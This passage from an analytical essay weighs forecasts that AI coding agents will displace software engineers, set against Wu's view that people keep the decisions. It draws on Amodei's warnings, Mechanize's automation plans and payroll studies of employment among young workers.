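People who expect AI to eliminate programming jobs on a large scale can accept most of what Wu says about demand. They think agents will produce far more software without needing many engineers. Some expect agents to take over the decisions as well as the routine work, which would leave Wu's architects with little to do. Others worry that companies may stop hiring beginners long before agents can replace senior engineers. They argue against Wu's view without naming him.

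### Agents that make the decisions too

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. His forecast was about office work in general, not just software engineering.

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that large, long-term job losses may be inherent in a technology that reproduces human thinking so broadly, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). Workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines could move to work that machines couldn't do, but those who lose their jobs to AI have nowhere obvious to go if it can learn the next job as easily as the last one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if AI keeps improving with computing power for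 another year or two. That is roughly the earliest point at which Wu expects engineers to stop looking at code.

Amodei thinks governments can influence the pace of displacement. *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he wants incentives to slow or reduce it, and measures such as a universal basic income if demand for labour falls more permanently. In November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) described him as warning that AI could replace "some" entry-level office jobs within five years. "Some" is a much weaker claim than half, but the wording is Puri's and Amodei may not have changed his mind.

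Amodei has a commercial interest too, since Anthropic sells Claude Code, and a warning that AI can do an employee's job also advertises the product. His own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). That doesn't rule out a forecast for 2030, but for now the forecast is based on what Amodei expects AI to be able to do rather than on jobs already lost.

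Mechanize makes the argument for software specifically. The company builds automatically graded practice tasks that AI laboratories use to train their models. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) blame the weaknesses of coding agents on a shortage of good practice tasks. They think a model should first learn from records of professionals at work and then practise in realistic simulated workplaces, with rewards for good results. They compare today's practice tasks to the text available in 1980, which would have been far too little to train GPT-4 with any amount of computing power.

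The hard part is grading the agent's work. A computer can easily check whether a change passes tests, but it is much harder to check whether the code will be easy to maintain, or whether the agent understood a customer who wasn't quite sure what to ask for.

Mechanize's founders agree with Wu almost completely about the short term. They make the same comparison with assembly language, and they point out that the number of software engineers grew over 25 years even as ready-made code replaced a lot of manual coding. They expect engineers to move into planning and coordination, and later into management, "until these responsibilities can be automated too."

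They also think this could take a surprisingly long time. An engineer's whole job includes nearly everything a person can do at a computer, so software engineering may be among the last office jobs to be automated, even though AI was applied to it early. They give no date, and Wu's forecast for 2027 to 2029 could come true before theirs does.

Agents are improving fast enough that full automation is worth taking seriously. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how often an agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

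Many of the projects have nothing to do with software, and the client has already made many of the decisions by describing what each project should deliver. A client who relied on Fable 5.2 would also get substandard work on nearly six in ten projects, and would need someone who could identify which ones.

### What Wu thinks will be left for people

Wu responded to a version of this argument on Cheeky Pint, when Collison asked whether better models would make coding tools obsolete. He was defending his company more than his profession. He described a "nihilist" view in which AI keeps getting better at using a computer until people have nothing left to do on one, and he admitted that this view is very hard to disprove.

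Wu's main objection was that real software engineering is "so messy." A model can't be good at Angular upgrades if it has never seen Angular, and every company has its own tools and habits. He also argued that if AI learns to score 100% on any benchmark, the hard part becomes deciding what the benchmark should be. For example, someone still has to decide what would make a new feature a success.

Wu and Mechanize have identified the same obstacle, but Mechanize's business is removing it. Its engineers write the tasks and the graders, mostly by prompting coding agents, and Mechanize says it has already automated parts of that process. The number of jobs left depends on how often people have to define success. Every AI company can use the same grader to check that an upgraded page behaves like the old one, but a bank that wants a better mortgage application has to work out what "better" means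 for its own customers, and then do it again for the next product.

For now the messiness creates work, even at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all of it. In its job advertisement *Junior Software Engineer*, the company tells applicants that models still fail at the parts of software engineering that take judgement.

On *AI & I*, Wu argued that people always end up doing whatever machines can't. He said technology such as the tractor had long ago automated more than 80% of the work people did 1,000 years ago. He imagined a future in which technology does 99.99% of the work and makes people 10,000 times faster, and they still insist they are doing the important part.

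This is a decent answer to anyone who expects people to run out of work altogether. But the tractor is a poor example for a forecast about one profession, because it left people with plenty of work that was mostly outside farming.

Narayanan and Kapoor try to explain why software should turn out differently from farming. They point out that people can only eat so much, whereas the amount of software has grown a millionfold. They also argue that once AI can make a decision, every competitor can have it made just as cheaply, so companies compete on the harder decisions that remain. They see no limit to this because software keeps getting more complex.

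Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 GitHub developers in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. This is good evidence that writing code was not what held these developers back. It is weaker evidence that deciding and checking will always need people, because the agents in the study were older than the ones that now score 41.3% on freelance projects. Narayanan and Kapoor add that society can legally require people to take responsibility for software even if AI no longer needs their help. This would protect some jobs, though one person can sign off on a lot of code.

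### Who will hire beginners

Wu thinks beginners will benefit. On *AI & I* he compared the first years of many professions to hazing, in which new people do the boring work before they move on to something interesting. With agents doing that work, he expects those years to be more like an officers' school, where beginners learn to make decisions from the start.

The boring work also paid for junior engineers' training. According to Lenny's Newsletter, the five tasks Devin does best are fixing the visible parts of a product, upgrading versions, writing documentation, responding to incidents and testing. The list accompanied a September 2025 podcast episode whose title had Devin replacing junior engineers. A company could give such tasks to a beginner and get useful work for the salary while the beginner learned how real systems break. If Devin does them for less, a company that hires a beginner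 has to pay for the training without getting that useful work in return.

Unlike an army, which has to train its own officers, a software company can let a competitor train engineers and then offer them higher pay. If enough companies do this, few will train anyone. Cognition itself employs many former founders and is hardly a training ground for new engineers.

In *The Decline of the Software Drafter*, Congdon (2025) offers a less optimistic comparison than Wu's bricklayers. In the mid-1900s, architects and engineers relied on drafters to draw up their plans. Computer-aided design, particularly AutoCAD from the early 1980s, then automated much of the drawing. Architecture survived as a profession, but drafters who needed new jobs couldn't count on becoming architects.

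Not everyone with experience in the industry thinks beginners are most at risk. Willison (2026) quotes the findings of a retreat held by the consultancy Thoughtworks, which concluded that juniors are better with AI tools than senior engineers because they have no old habits to unlearn. The participants worried more about mid-level engineers who joined during the long hiring boom and may never have learned the fundamentals. They discussed apprenticeships and job rotation as remedies, but acknowledged that no organization had solved the problem. These findings are the participants' impressions, and being good with agents doesn't necessarily get a junior hired.

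### Young workers on American payrolls

The best evidence on hiring comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of companies up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

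Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% from its 2022 level in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The most exposed occupations therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these companies grew by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed group.

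The gap is growing, but more slowly than a comparison of successive versions of the paper suggests. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a gap of 16%, but used a different calculation, which adjusted for shocks to individual companies. On the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

Sivan's *Canaries in the AI-First Workplace* reports that, in the study's first version, the number of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% between October 2022 and July 2025.

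Companies have mostly hired fewer young people instead of laying off those they had. Young workers in the most exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022. This is what we would expect if the critics are right about beginners, and layoff figures would not show the drop in hiring.

The researchers also used data on how people use Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Employment fell among young workers in the first group but was flat or rising in the second, especially for workers over 40. Wu expects AI to mostly help engineers, but Devin takes a ticket and returns finished code, which is a clear case of AI doing the task.

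### Interest rates, over-hiring and other causes

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Interest rates started rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. They tested several such explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25:

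| Adjusted for | Employment gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference, but the researchers concede that their measure of sensitivity to them mainly reflects goods-producing industries. It could easily miss a software startup that stopped hiring because venture funding had become expensive.

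Over-hiring explains only part of the decline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others early in the pandemic and had lost that gain by November 2022. If companies had only been correcting for over-hiring, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points.

Adjusting for education matters most, halving the gap. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. Or AI may be especially good at the written knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. This second explanation would count against Wu's expectation that a theoretical computer science degree will gain value.

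The gap is nearly the same without computer occupations, so a slump in technology hiring can't explain what happened to young office workers in general. But this doesn't show what happened to young developers. They may have suffered simultaneously from AI, the end of the hiring boom and a 2022 tax change that stopped American companies from deducting software development costs immediately. The study supports Amodei's warning about office work better than it supports any claim about software engineers.

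The ADP data may also exaggerate the gap for the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it could be due to chance. The two sources are closer for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. Many software engineers work in those industries, so the national discrepancy is less of a reason to dismiss the results for them. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' August summary, also reports that estimates adjusting for each company's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method of calculation.

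### Layoffs, job postings and the profession as a whole

Companies that announce layoffs often mention AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor found other explanations for the best-known cases of 2026. Block cut 4,000 jobs in February after more than tripling its staff during the pandemic. Snap cut about 1,000 in April after an activist investor demanded savings. Intuit cut 3,000 in May, and its chief executive denied that the cuts had anything to do with AI.

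New York State has asked companies since March 2025 whether AI contributed to their mass layoffs. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers. But companies may prefer not to report this, and the payroll study cites suggestive evidence from California that college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI are laid off at higher rates.

Some employers are cutting jobs before AI has replaced anyone. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made them because of AI already in use. Engineers can lose their jobs because employers expect AI to replace them, even if that expectation is wrong. A company that cuts too early may have to hire again, though.

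Job postings are more favorable to Wu's view. In early 2026, postings for software engineers in the United States were up about 11% from a year earlier. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors note that AI may lead employers to advertise more positions with less intention of filling them.

The most useful estimate for the profession as a whole comes from Federal Reserve economists, whose study Narayanan and Kapoor summarize. The economists estimate that the number of software engineers in the United States is still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. After three years at that rate, the profession would be roughly 9% smaller than it would have been otherwise. The estimate excludes self-employment, so part of the shortfall may be engineers who now work for themselves.

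American statistics count programmers, who mainly write code to someone else's design, separately from software engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that programming has been shrinking for a long time and pays much less than software engineering. Wu expects agents to take over that kind of work, so a further fall in the number of programmers would count against his view only if those who lost their jobs didn't find work as engineers.
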